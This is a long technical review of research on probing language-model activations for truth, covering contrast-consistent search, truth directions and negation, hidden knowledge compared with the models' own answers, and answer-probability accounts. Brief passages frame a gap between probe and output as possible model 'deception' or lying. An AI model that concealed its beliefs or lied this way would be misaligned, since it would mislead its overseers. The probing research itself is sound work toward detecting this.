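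In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a truth probe without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from yes-no questions and pairs each with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). It relies on exactly one of the two being true, but doesn't require knowing which.

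The activations for the two versions differ in at least two ways, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe followed by the logistic function then turns each adjusted activation into a number $p$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average over all questions of

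$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by returning 0.5 for everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises a pair in which neither probability is near zero. A probe could minimise the confidence loss alone by returning 0 for everything.

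| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row shows why the outputs aren't degrees of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe returning 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its loss by returning 0.99 and 0.01 instead, however unsure the model is.

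Swapping all the probe's "true" and "false" outputs also leaves the loss unchanged, so training cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so the score could not fall below 50%.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets, which covered film and product reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. With one model excluded because it had already trained on most of the datasets, CCS, which uses no labels, averaged 71.2%, compared with 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. CCS also did slightly better than the models' own answers. The best evidence for a general truth direction was that a probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other tasks, slightly more than probes trained on each task separately.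 But GPT-J, the only model tested that was built like today's chatbots, reached only 61.7%.

### Why a low loss doesn't identify truth

Burns and colleagues were betting that few features other than truth satisfy this kind of consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions does. Let $h$ be any such feature, for example whether the question contains an even number of letters, with $h = 1$ for yes and $h = 0$ for no. Define a probe by $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. Then

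$$L = \big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0 + 0$$

A probe that answers every question according to its letter count achieves the lowest possible loss. The proof shows only that such a probe exists as a function. A linear probe can't necessarily compute that function from the activations, and training might not find it. But the proof does show that the loss gives no reason to expect a probe to track truth in particular. What training finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

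Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS on LLaMA-30B with plain statements and their negations. The loss fell close to zero (0.003 to 0.013), but accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. Usually the probe had learned to detect the word "not". At one layer it gave affirmative statements an average of 0.99 and negated ones an average of 0.01, although about half of each group were true. These figures come from probes with a hidden layer. A linear probe can't easily take this shortcut, because normalisation gives both groups the same average activation and therefore the same average raw score. However, Levinstein and Herrmann report near-chance accuracy for all the variants they tried, so detecting "not" was probably not the only problem.

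Farquhar and colleagues deliberately added a distracting word to prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative. Half the prompts, chosen at random, got "Banana" and the other half got "Shed". On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the CCS probes' accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, sorted the prompts into banana and shed with 100% accuracy. Both versions of a question end in the same word, so a probe that relied only on that word would score them alike and fail the consistency term. The probe must have used a combination of the word and the answer, so the model's activations must encode even this useless combination along some direction.

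In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the reviewer's. They may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in the answer matched the one earlier in the prompt, so Farquhar and colleagues warn against concluding that CCS had found Alice's beliefs.

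In a third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the final text. The examples in the prompt showed her classifying texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies but did well on other topics. Simpler methods, such as taking the direction along which the paired activations differ most, mostly still gave the correct answer.

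In all of these experiments, logistic regression with labels still worked well, so the right answer was readable in the activations, but CCS had picked out something more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that this happens because normalisation removes the most prominent difference within each pair, the yes-or-no ending, but the next most prominent difference need not reflect knowledge.

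A 2023 audit cited by Farquhar and colleagues showed that CCS can find many directions that work about equally well, even without a planted distraction. It ran the search twenty times on the same activations, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the twenty rounds. On UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, it went from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second. On new questions, some of the trained probes had a higher loss than a probe that returns 0.4 for everything, which gets $0.2^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.2$.

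The twenty good directions seem to capture parts of a single difference rather than twenty separate representations of truth, because removing the difference of means from the activations brought both CCS and logistic regression down to chance. Similarly, each entry in the two-number model described earlier classified every statement perfectly on its own but captured only part of a single difference. But anyone who wants to read the model's beliefs on a new question still has to choose among the directions, which may disagree on questions unlike those in the training set. The research group EleutherAI found that results varied so much between runs, datasets and models that getting a good probe may take many trials.

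### The case for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark thought that messy data might explain many of these failures. They wrote sets of short statements that were uncontroversially true or false, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", and negated versions of some of them. Other sets compared numbers or translated Spanish words. They read LLaMA-13B's activations at the full stop ending each statement.

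Probes transferred well between subjects. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on comparisons of numbers, and these scored at least 92% on Spanish translations with every fitting method they used. One of those methods was CCS, so CCS works better on clean, uniform sentences than Levinstein and Herrmann's results suggest.

Probes trained only on affirmative sentences about cities still transferred poorly to negated ones, and the directions that separated true from false in the two sets were roughly perpendicular. Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only features that correlate with truth in each set. It might have a separate truth direction for each type of statement. Or it might have one general truth direction, which probes trained on narrow data mix with other features.

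They favour the last explanation, which would work as in this two-dimensional example. Suppose the model encodes truth along $(1,1)$, and encodes whether the city and country are associated with each other along $(-1,1)$. In a true affirmative sentence the city and country are associated, which gives $(1,1) + (-1,1) = (0,2)$, and a false one gives $(0,-2)$. Negation reverses this relationship. "Paris is not in Japan" is true but pairs a city with the wrong country, which gives $(1,1) - (-1,1) = (2,0)$, and a false negation gives $(-2,0)$. A probe trained on affirmative sentences therefore learns the vertical axis and one trained on negated sentences learns the horizontal axis, so the two probes are at right angles, as observed. If we train on both sets, the difference between the means of the true and false statements is $(2,2)$, which points along truth. In the real model, too, training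 on statements together with their opposites improved transfer.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were detecting likely text. They trained other probes on 10,000 non-factual texts to distinguish those ending in the token LLaMA-13B ranked most likely from those ending in the 100th most likely. If truth probes only measured likelihood, these likelihood probes should separate true from false statements about as well as the truth probes do. They beat chance on some sets, but they did badly on negated statements, where true sentences tend to be less likely (people rarely write "Paris is not in Japan"), and on comparisons of numbers, where truth and likelihood are almost unrelated.

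This is good evidence that the activations encode something about truth beyond plausibility.

### One direction or two

A year later Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler made the account of negation more precise in *Truth is Universal*. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, summarise the proposal and test it. It uses two directions. Along the general direction $t_G$, true statements separate from false ones whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$, affirmative statements separate correctly and negated ones the wrong way round. With $\tau = 1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $p = 1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones, the part of the activation that depends on truth is roughly

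$$\tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

For affirmative statements this equals $\tau(t_G + t_P)$, so a probe trained on them picks up both directions. For negated statements it equals $\tau(t_G - t_P)$, so the $t_P$ part pushes the same probe toward the wrong answer. If that part is larger than the $t_G$ part, the probe misclassifies most negated statements. The city example fits this formula with $t_G = (1,1)$ and $t_P = (-1,1)$, since the city and country in a sentence belong together exactly when the sentence is affirmative and true or negated and false.

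Bürger and colleagues analysed only layer 12. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the balance between the two directions shifts from layer to layer. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$, whose share was falling. The two-direction account therefore describes a middle stage of the model's computation.

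The choice of layer helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. A probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities separated true from false in new sentences of the same kind almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, its AUROC was about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning it ranked almost every false sentence above almost every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. Someone who chose an early layer because the probe did well on held-out affirmative sentences would therefore have a direction that fails on negated ones.

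### Instructions and harder questions

Poulis and colleagues also changed the prompt. The model saw either the statement alone or the statement with "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. For simple factual statements, the probe directions in these two conditions were nearly at right angles, while probes from differently worded instructions pointed in similar directions. The instruction to judge can't be the whole cause, because the directions stayed close to those for the statement alone when "Answer:" was left out, and a meaningless prefix of the same length ("Green table running bright") also shifted them, though less.

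Asking the model to judge the statement also made some probes work on more kinds of statement. When the model saw only the statement, probes trained on arithmetic with two operations transferred weakly to simple facts about cities. When the model was also told to judge the statement, their average AUROC on those facts was 0.96. A model that only has to continue a text may not work out whether a sum is correct, which could explain the difference, but Poulis and colleagues did not test this.

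Their main result is that probes trained on easy statements can fail on harder ones. They used facts about the locations of cities and changed only how much work each statement takes to check. Probes trained on single facts transferred well to negations and to "both A and B" statements, but poorly to statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Training on a harder task didn't solve this. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82 on lists of the same length. The drop began at three cities. Lists of two may not require counting, because the model can check whether both cities are in the country. Similarly, probes trained on sums with one operation did worse on sums with two and worse still on sums with three.

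Poulis and colleagues take the 0.82 as evidence that the model can do the counting, and that the transfer therefore failed for some other reason. This is plausible, but they didn't check the model's answers, so it isn't established. If a model often loses count when reading a list of five cities, no direction could separate true from false statements perfectly, and a probe might reach 0.82 by combining partial clues. The harder statements were also longer. All four models in the study had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger models could have different limits.

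In other studies, too, probes generally transferred well between similar statements and less well between dissimilar ones. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one task failed on others, but training on more than 40 varied datasets helped. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Hadas Orgad and colleagues probed for errors in models' own answers and found transfer only between tasks that require similar skills. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) partly confirmed the earlier findings on more realistic statements, but found that transfer to text the model generated remained difficult.

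### Truth or recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes for wrong answers in text the model writes itself mainly detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, which often goes with being right.

Cheang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences and divided the wrong answers into two kinds. A model may give "Portland" as the birthplace of the obscure Brenda Johnston because it has no information about her, but "Chicago" as Barack Obama's because it strongly associates him with that city. To tell the two kinds apart, the researchers stopped the model from attending to the person's name and measured how far its predictions shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated with the subject. Llama gave 3,506 correct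 answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

They then trained a separate probe for each kind of error, using 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers. On Llama, the best probe separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93. For associated errors, the best AUROC was 0.69 on Llama and 0.63 on Mistral. The number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page, a measure that doesn't use activations, reached 0.87 on unassociated errors and 0.48 on associated ones. Probes that appear to detect truth could therefore be largely detecting how famous the subject is.

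Some of this gap follows from the way Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They defined associated errors as those where the model relies on the subject at least as much as in a typical correct answer, which makes these errors likely to resemble correct answers inside the model. They also found similarities that this sorting doesn't guarantee, such as equally strong activations for the subject's name in early layers. The AUROC of 0.69 is also consistent with the model encoding some information about correctness beyond recall.

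The experiment doesn't show that Marks and Tegmark's probes detect recall. Those probes classify complete statements, half of them false, about subjects the model knows. Recall of the subject alone can't separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan", because both are about Paris. A probe could separate them by detecting whether the statement matches what the model recalls, but a direction that tracked such matches across all kinds of statement would be close to a truth direction.

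### What new statements can show about belief

When a probe works on a new kind of statement, the result rules out the possibility that it detects some other feature that doesn't match truth in the new set. For example, tests on negated statements ruled out the association between a city and its country, because negating a statement reverses its truth but leaves that association in place. No labelled set can rule out the possibility that a probe detects what informed people would say, because informed people supply the labels.

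If a model has learned a false belief, a belief direction should represent it as true. A perfect score on questions the model gets wrong would therefore be evidence that a probe doesn't detect belief, unless there is some reason to think the model knows the right answers despite answering wrongly. Most test sets can't be used to tell whether a probe tracks truth or belief, because researchers choose statements the model is likely to know.

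The associated errors in Cheang and colleagues' study come closer to the test we need, but the probes' low AUROC on them has two possible explanations. One is that the models believe their mistakes. If a model believes Obama was born in Chicago, a good belief probe should miss the error. The other is that the probes fail to detect what the models believe. A model might answer "Chicago" but reject the finished sentence "Obama was born in Chicago", in which case a good probe should catch the error. Cheang and colleagues did not ask the models to judge their own completed sentences, so we can't tell which explanation is correct.

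A probe can be accurate on every subject and still not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are the opposite of what he believes. A probe trained on correct labels could likewise use a model's internal activations to give accurate answers that differ from the model's beliefs. The uncle's own trades would show what he believes, and the equivalent for a model is evidence about how it uses the direction the probe finds.

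A failure on new statements is harder to interpret because the cause may be the probe, the layer or the model. The first step is to train a new probe on the new kind of statement. If the new probe also fails, the model may lack the information, or may encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read at that layer. If it succeeds, the information is there and the old direction missed it, as happened with lists of five cities. The next step is to train one probe on both kinds of statement and test it on a third. If it works on the third kind, the original probe had probably mixed truth with something else, as Marks and Tegmark's did when trained only on affirmative sentences. If it works only on the kinds it was trained on, the model may represent truth separately for different kinds of statement, in which case no single direction would meet the uniformity standard.

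## Comparing probes with the model's own answers

A probe of a model's activations can give the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, even if the model doesn't know more than its output shows. Researchers have trained the probe on labelled examples, while the model has often seen only the question. The model's answer also leaves out most of its output, since it shows which option scored highest but not by how much. To find out whether activations hold something the model doesn't express, we have to compare the probe with the model's full output, including the score for each option.

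### Kinds of disagreement

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with those of linear probes on their last layer. In one example, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 when asked "Is Sting a police officer?", while the probe gives "yes" only a 0.1 chance of being correct. Earlier researchers had likened such cases to lying. Liu and colleagues use the word "deception", in quotation marks, only when the model and the probe are both confident and the probe is right. When the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure, they call it confabulation. They also found that the probe sometimes does better on one group of questions and the model on another.

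Confident contradictions were common only on CREAK, a set of true and false statements written by crowdworkers, and the probes also made many errors on it. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were right 50.4% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the probe. On science questions, the model was right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%. A weighted average of their predictions raised accuracy to 90.5%, so the model's answers must have contained some information that the probe missed.

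Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' lead to better calibration, meaning the probes' confidence more closely matched how often they were right. After they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the question-answer pairs, its answers were 6.9% more accurate than the probe's on the science questions and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, but the probe was still more accurate, by 1.7%, on a set of yes-or-no questions.

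GPT-J's score of 50.4% is suspicious because a model that calls almost every statement true will get about 50% right on a balanced set, even if its output scores separate the true statements from the false ones. Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably have changed the CREAK result.

### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the idea that models know more than they say precise enough to test. They start from any score $S(q,a)$ that rates an answer $a$ to a question $q$. A model's knowledge, relative to that score, is the share of pairs of one correct answer $a$ and one wrong answer $\tilde a$ that the score puts in the right order:

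$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, and an internal one may also use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

One of their questions, put to Gemma 2 9B, was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Two of the candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put "BMW" first, at 0.76, and ordered three of the eight pairs correctly, so $K = 0.375$. Ranking them by the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether an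 answer was correct ordered five pairs correctly, and ranking them with a linear probe ordered all eight correctly.

The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, had a language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. They trained the probe on questions about other people and things so that it couldn't memorise the facts in the test. The probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, it was 12.5% for Qwen3-32B.

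Gekhman and colleagues' most surprising result is that in 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. They describe the model as knowing these answers perfectly, which is generous, because the probe can also rank an answer first by luck or because it fits the question better than the alternatives do, such as a bus company when the question is about a bus.

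The probe was also far from reliable. Using it to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% (the model's default answer) to 23.7%, but the samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of questions.

Knowledge counts as hidden only if a probe outperforms every external score, and the study tried only three external scores. Asking the model whether an answer was true worked better than both measures of how likely the model was to generate it, for every model and type of question, which is why Llama's gap was so small. Some knowledge that seems hidden when a model has to produce an answer is therefore available when it only has to recognise one. A better way of asking might shrink the gap further.

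### An answer lost at the threshold

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters. Each problem listed premises and a conclusion, and the model had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions followed. The others differed from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning, usually a negation. The model answered YES to all 1,200 problems, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

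A linear probe on layer 18 separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964 on argument structures it had not seen in training. The model's own logit margin between YES and NO, which can be read without any training, already had an AUROC of 0.887, so much of what the probe found was not hidden. The margin was generally larger for valid conclusions, but the model answered YES to invalid ones too because every margin was above zero. The mean margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

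Suppose, for example, that two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. With the cut-off at zero, the model answers YES to all four. With the cut-off at 3.5, it gets all four right, although the margins haven't changed. Villuri and colleagues fitted a cut-off on 29 of the 30 argument structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The fitted cut-off was about 2.9, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Accuracy was also 81% when they used the median margin as the cut-off, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

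Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. Accuracy rose to 82%, and the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. The order of the margins changed much less (rank correlation 0.79 between the two prompts), so the examples seem mostly to have moved the margins towards zero rather than taught the model logic. Across 90 combinations of model, question wording and answer labels, accuracy tended to be lower when the average margin was further from zero (rank correlation −0.93).

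Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be no better than chance:

| Case | AUROC of logit margin | AUROC of probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Move the cut-off |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Read the activations |
| Absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | None at this stage |

Only the concealed case fits the popular picture of a model that knows something its output doesn't reveal. The miscalibrated model agrees with both true and false statements, but it assigns a lower probability to agreeing with the false ones, so its output probabilities still distinguish the two. "Absent" means only that a linear probe finds nothing.

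A second task tested whether the method would show an absence. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model is asked whether a stated final position is right. Each wrong position was the correct endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not indicate the answer. For paths of four to six moves, the margin reached 0.54 and the probe 0.58. For paths of two or three moves, they reached 0.59 and 0.70. The shorter paths come closest to the concealed case, but the probe was still often wrong on them.

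Villuri and colleagues call the probe's remaining lead over the margin on the logic task thin, which is debatable for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. With that model, the margin put 11.3% of valid-invalid pairs in the wrong order and the probe 3.6%, so the probe made about two thirds fewer errors. The lead shrank from 7.7 percentage points to 1.0 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.8 for an 8-billion one. The 4-billion model answered 82 problems wrongly, and the probe got 63% of those right. But the probe also missed about 30 problems that the model had answered correctly, so overall accuracy rose only from 93.2% to 95.0%.

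The probe's score also depended partly on how plausible the conclusions sounded. A probe still scored 0.82 with the premises removed from the prompt, because many invalid conclusions sound implausible on their own. When the invalid conclusion was a natural sentence with two of its roles swapped, the score without premises fell to 0.59, while the score with premises stayed at 0.92. This is better evidence that the model had computed whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

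Moving the cut-off can't fix every failure. When the answers were arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options, meaning it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. A misplaced cut-off doesn't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues either. Their measure compares answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every score would leave $K$ unchanged.

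### Probes against stronger baselines

A probe's lead over the model's own answers depends on how researchers score those answers. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report that a direction computed from fifty labelled questions beat the model's own scores by up to 32 percentage points on two tests of knowledge. They scored each answer by the log-probability of its text, which depends on wording and length as well as on whether the model believes the answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues found that asking the model whether an answer was true worked better than this kind of score, so asking might narrow the lead here too.

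The lead was even larger, at 38 to 52 points, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On such questions, one would expect a model's output to favour a popular falsehood over an answer it represents as true. But a direction fitted to TruthfulQA could also have picked up the writing style of its correct answers. Armstrong and colleagues found that the TruthfulQA direction was nearly at right angles to the directions from the knowledge tests in two of the three models they compared, which suggests that it tracks something different.

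Other studies find that most of a probe's signal is available from the output. Carmichael's *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to an error detector that already used output information raised its AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. On a task where the detector was already nearly perfect, the gain was at most 0.004.

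When the model writes a longer answer, the visible text may be enough to predict whether the answer is correct, without the model's output scores. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions and tried to predict which were correct from ten features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete. Under strict marking, these features reached an AUROC of 0.95 for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.82 for probes. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognize from the text.

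The case for hidden knowledge seems stronger for numbers that a language model rarely states. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model fitted to activations with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's text did, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models of up to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasoned at length before answering. But an accurate estimate may not be a stored fact. If the activations for a region's name encode that it is urban and wealthy, the linear model can use this to estimate the region's unemployment rate well, whether or not the language model made that estimate itself.

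### Correct answers or probable ones

What a correctness probe detects might be how likely the model is to give an answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose this as a general account. They call the set of all texts that lead to the same answer its answer basin. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and a page of reasoning that ends in "Paris" all belong to one basin. The basin's mass is their total probability:

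$$m_q(a) = \sum_{y \,\text{gives}\, a} P(y \mid q)$$

The hypothesis is that, once an answer is in the text, the activation lies further along some fixed direction when that answer has more mass. Before the model answers, another direction tracks how concentrated the mass is, which Yu and colleagues measure as the chance that two sampled answers agree, $\sum_a m_q(a)^2$. This is 0.82 if the model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, and 0.5 if it splits evenly between them. Probes for concentration correctly order 63% to 78% of pairs of new questions, depending on the model and task.

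Models usually give correct answers more probability mass than wrong ones, so correctness and mass are hard to tell apart. To separate them, Yu and colleagues trained one set of probes on pairs in which the model gave more mass to the correct answer, and another on pairs in which it gave more to the wrong answer. The correct answer carried the positive label in both. They tested both sets on the same new questions, using four models and three datasets covering science, social bias and safety. The first set beat a baseline that picks the answer whose text has the highest average log-probability. The second fell below that baseline in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. If the activations had contained a strong signal of correctness separate from mass, the second set could have learned it.

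In another experiment, they trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which answer had the higher probability under the model. On a four-choice science test, these probes still picked the correct answer 78% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50% for the baseline. Across the four models, the probes' accuracy ranged from 70% to 83%.

This comparison may overstate how well the probes perform. The baseline scores each answer without showing the model the alternatives, but the masses used to train the probes come from prompts that list all the options. The probes may only have learned to reproduce the better answers the model gives to those prompts. That would still support the hypothesis, but it wouldn't show that the probes recover more information than the model's output contains.

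The steering results support the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues averaged the activation differences between correct and wrong answers and added small multiples of the resulting vector to Gemma-3-4B's activations as it scored new answers. The vector was meant to make the model more accurate, but it raised the log-probability of whichever answer the model already favoured more than that of the alternative, even when the favoured answer was wrong.

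They had built this vector only from questions on which the model favoured the correct answer, so it necessarily mixed correctness with mass. The reversal shows that mass dominated the mixture. In a related comparison, vectors built from questions on which the model favoured the wrong answer pointed in almost the opposite direction, at least in a two-dimensional projection. This suggests that averaging over both kinds of question would leave little.

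The effect was weaker when a model reasoned before answering. On school mathematics problems, probes trained on cases where Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured the wrong answer still identified the right one 70.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for probes trained on cases where it favoured the right answer. In this setting, the model's representations may still have contained some information about correctness apart from mass.

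Gekhman and colleagues found answers that the probe ranked first but the model never produced in 1,000 samples. These are also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because the model must have given them very little probability. Yu and colleagues could reply that such answers might have a high probability if the prompt listed them as options. But then "probability" would mean something closer to the model's judgement of an answer than to its chance of producing it.

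Much of this is compatible with the view that these directions represent belief. Beliefs come in degrees, and a direction that tracked the model's confidence in each answer would score the wrong answer higher whenever the model was wrong. A belief detector should do this, even though it would be an error in a truth detector. *Not One Belief* (2026) found something similar in dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, where the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. But the probability that a model gives an answer isn't always its confidence that the answer is true. The two differ when a model lies or plays a role, and Yu and colleagues did not test prompts that separate them.

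### One model's activations against another's

Some probes use a model's activations on the question alone to predict whether the model will answer correctly. If they work, the model might have some information about its own knowledge, or the probes might just be detecting that the question is hard, which other models' activations could also reveal.

Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by predicting whether each model would answer correctly, using its own activations and those of other models reading the same question. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On full test sets, a model's own activations had no general advantage. However, the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that detects whether Gemma will succeed also predicts Llama's success well.

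Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. On factual questions, probes on a model's own activations now outperformed probes on the other model's activations in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but on mathematics they had no advantage. The factual advantage was small, ranging from zero to 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers, in a follow-up that added Qwen3-32B. It was close to zero in early layers and grew with depth, as expected if it came from the model's attempt to recall the fact.

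Selecting questions where the models disagree probably exaggerates the advantage, because any information in Gemma's activations about Gemma's own success would lead to the wrong prediction for Llama. But this can only happen if activations carry some information about their own model's success, so the result is still evidence that they do.

How much a probe adds to what the question alone reveals seems to depend on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared probes with predictors that used only the question's wording, topic and expected difficulty. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was at most about 3 percentage points more accurate than the best of these predictors on Kazei's own questions. On Llama 3.2 3B, it was 21 to 25 points more accurate on two trivia datasets. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the probe's advantage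 was also small on a larger Qwen model. Kazei points out that Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions it tended to get confidently wrong, and that the reports on the other models don't mention such training.

These results concern a model's knowledge of itself, so they don't apply directly to truth directions. If two models both believe that Paris is in France, we should expect a probe to find that belief in either one, and finding it in the second would not be evidence that the first lacks it.

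### Information that does not reach the Yes/No answer

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a large gap between the accuracy of a probe and that of the models' own answers, and moving the cut-off did not close it. Their prompts describe situations that contradict common sense, such as a world where smoking prevents lung cancer, and ask a Yes/No question about cause and effect. On 80 such questions, eight models with up to 72 billion parameters answered between 35% and 52.5% correctly. A linear probe, trained only on questions where the evidence agreed with common sense, got at least 96.9% right on every model.

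Rescaling the Yes and No scores and shifting the cut-off left Qwen2.5-7B's answers about as bad as before. Making the model choose between A and B, where one meant "this causes that" and the other meant the reverse, raised its accuracy from 26% to 99%. So the information could reach the output, but the Yes/No question didn't bring it out. Villuri and colleagues had found the opposite on their logic task, where replacing YES and NO with letters ruined a good ranking, so neither format is a neutral way to measure what a model believes.

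Ding and Zhang also tested whether the model uses the direction. They measured how much the model's output changed within 30 pairs of questions that differ only in which event is the cause. Removing the direction near the end of the network cut this difference by 96%. Removing a random direction had almost no effect, and removing one fitted to nonsense questions cut it by 32%. But the evidence in these questions agrees with common sense, so the test doesn't show that the model uses the direction on the questions it gets wrong.

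On the questions that contradict common sense, pushing the activation along the direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Copying the whole activation from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. The copying result is weak evidence about the direction, because an activation so close to the output already contains most of the model's answer.

The gap between the probe and the model's own answers is also in some doubt. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the correct answer in their main test is partly tied to the format of the question, and they base their claim about the probe on a more carefully controlled set. On that set, Qwen2.5-14B's Yes/No answers and the probe's were all correct, which supports the claim that the direction is readable but shows no gap between the two. Probes trained on one wording also averaged only 67% on others.

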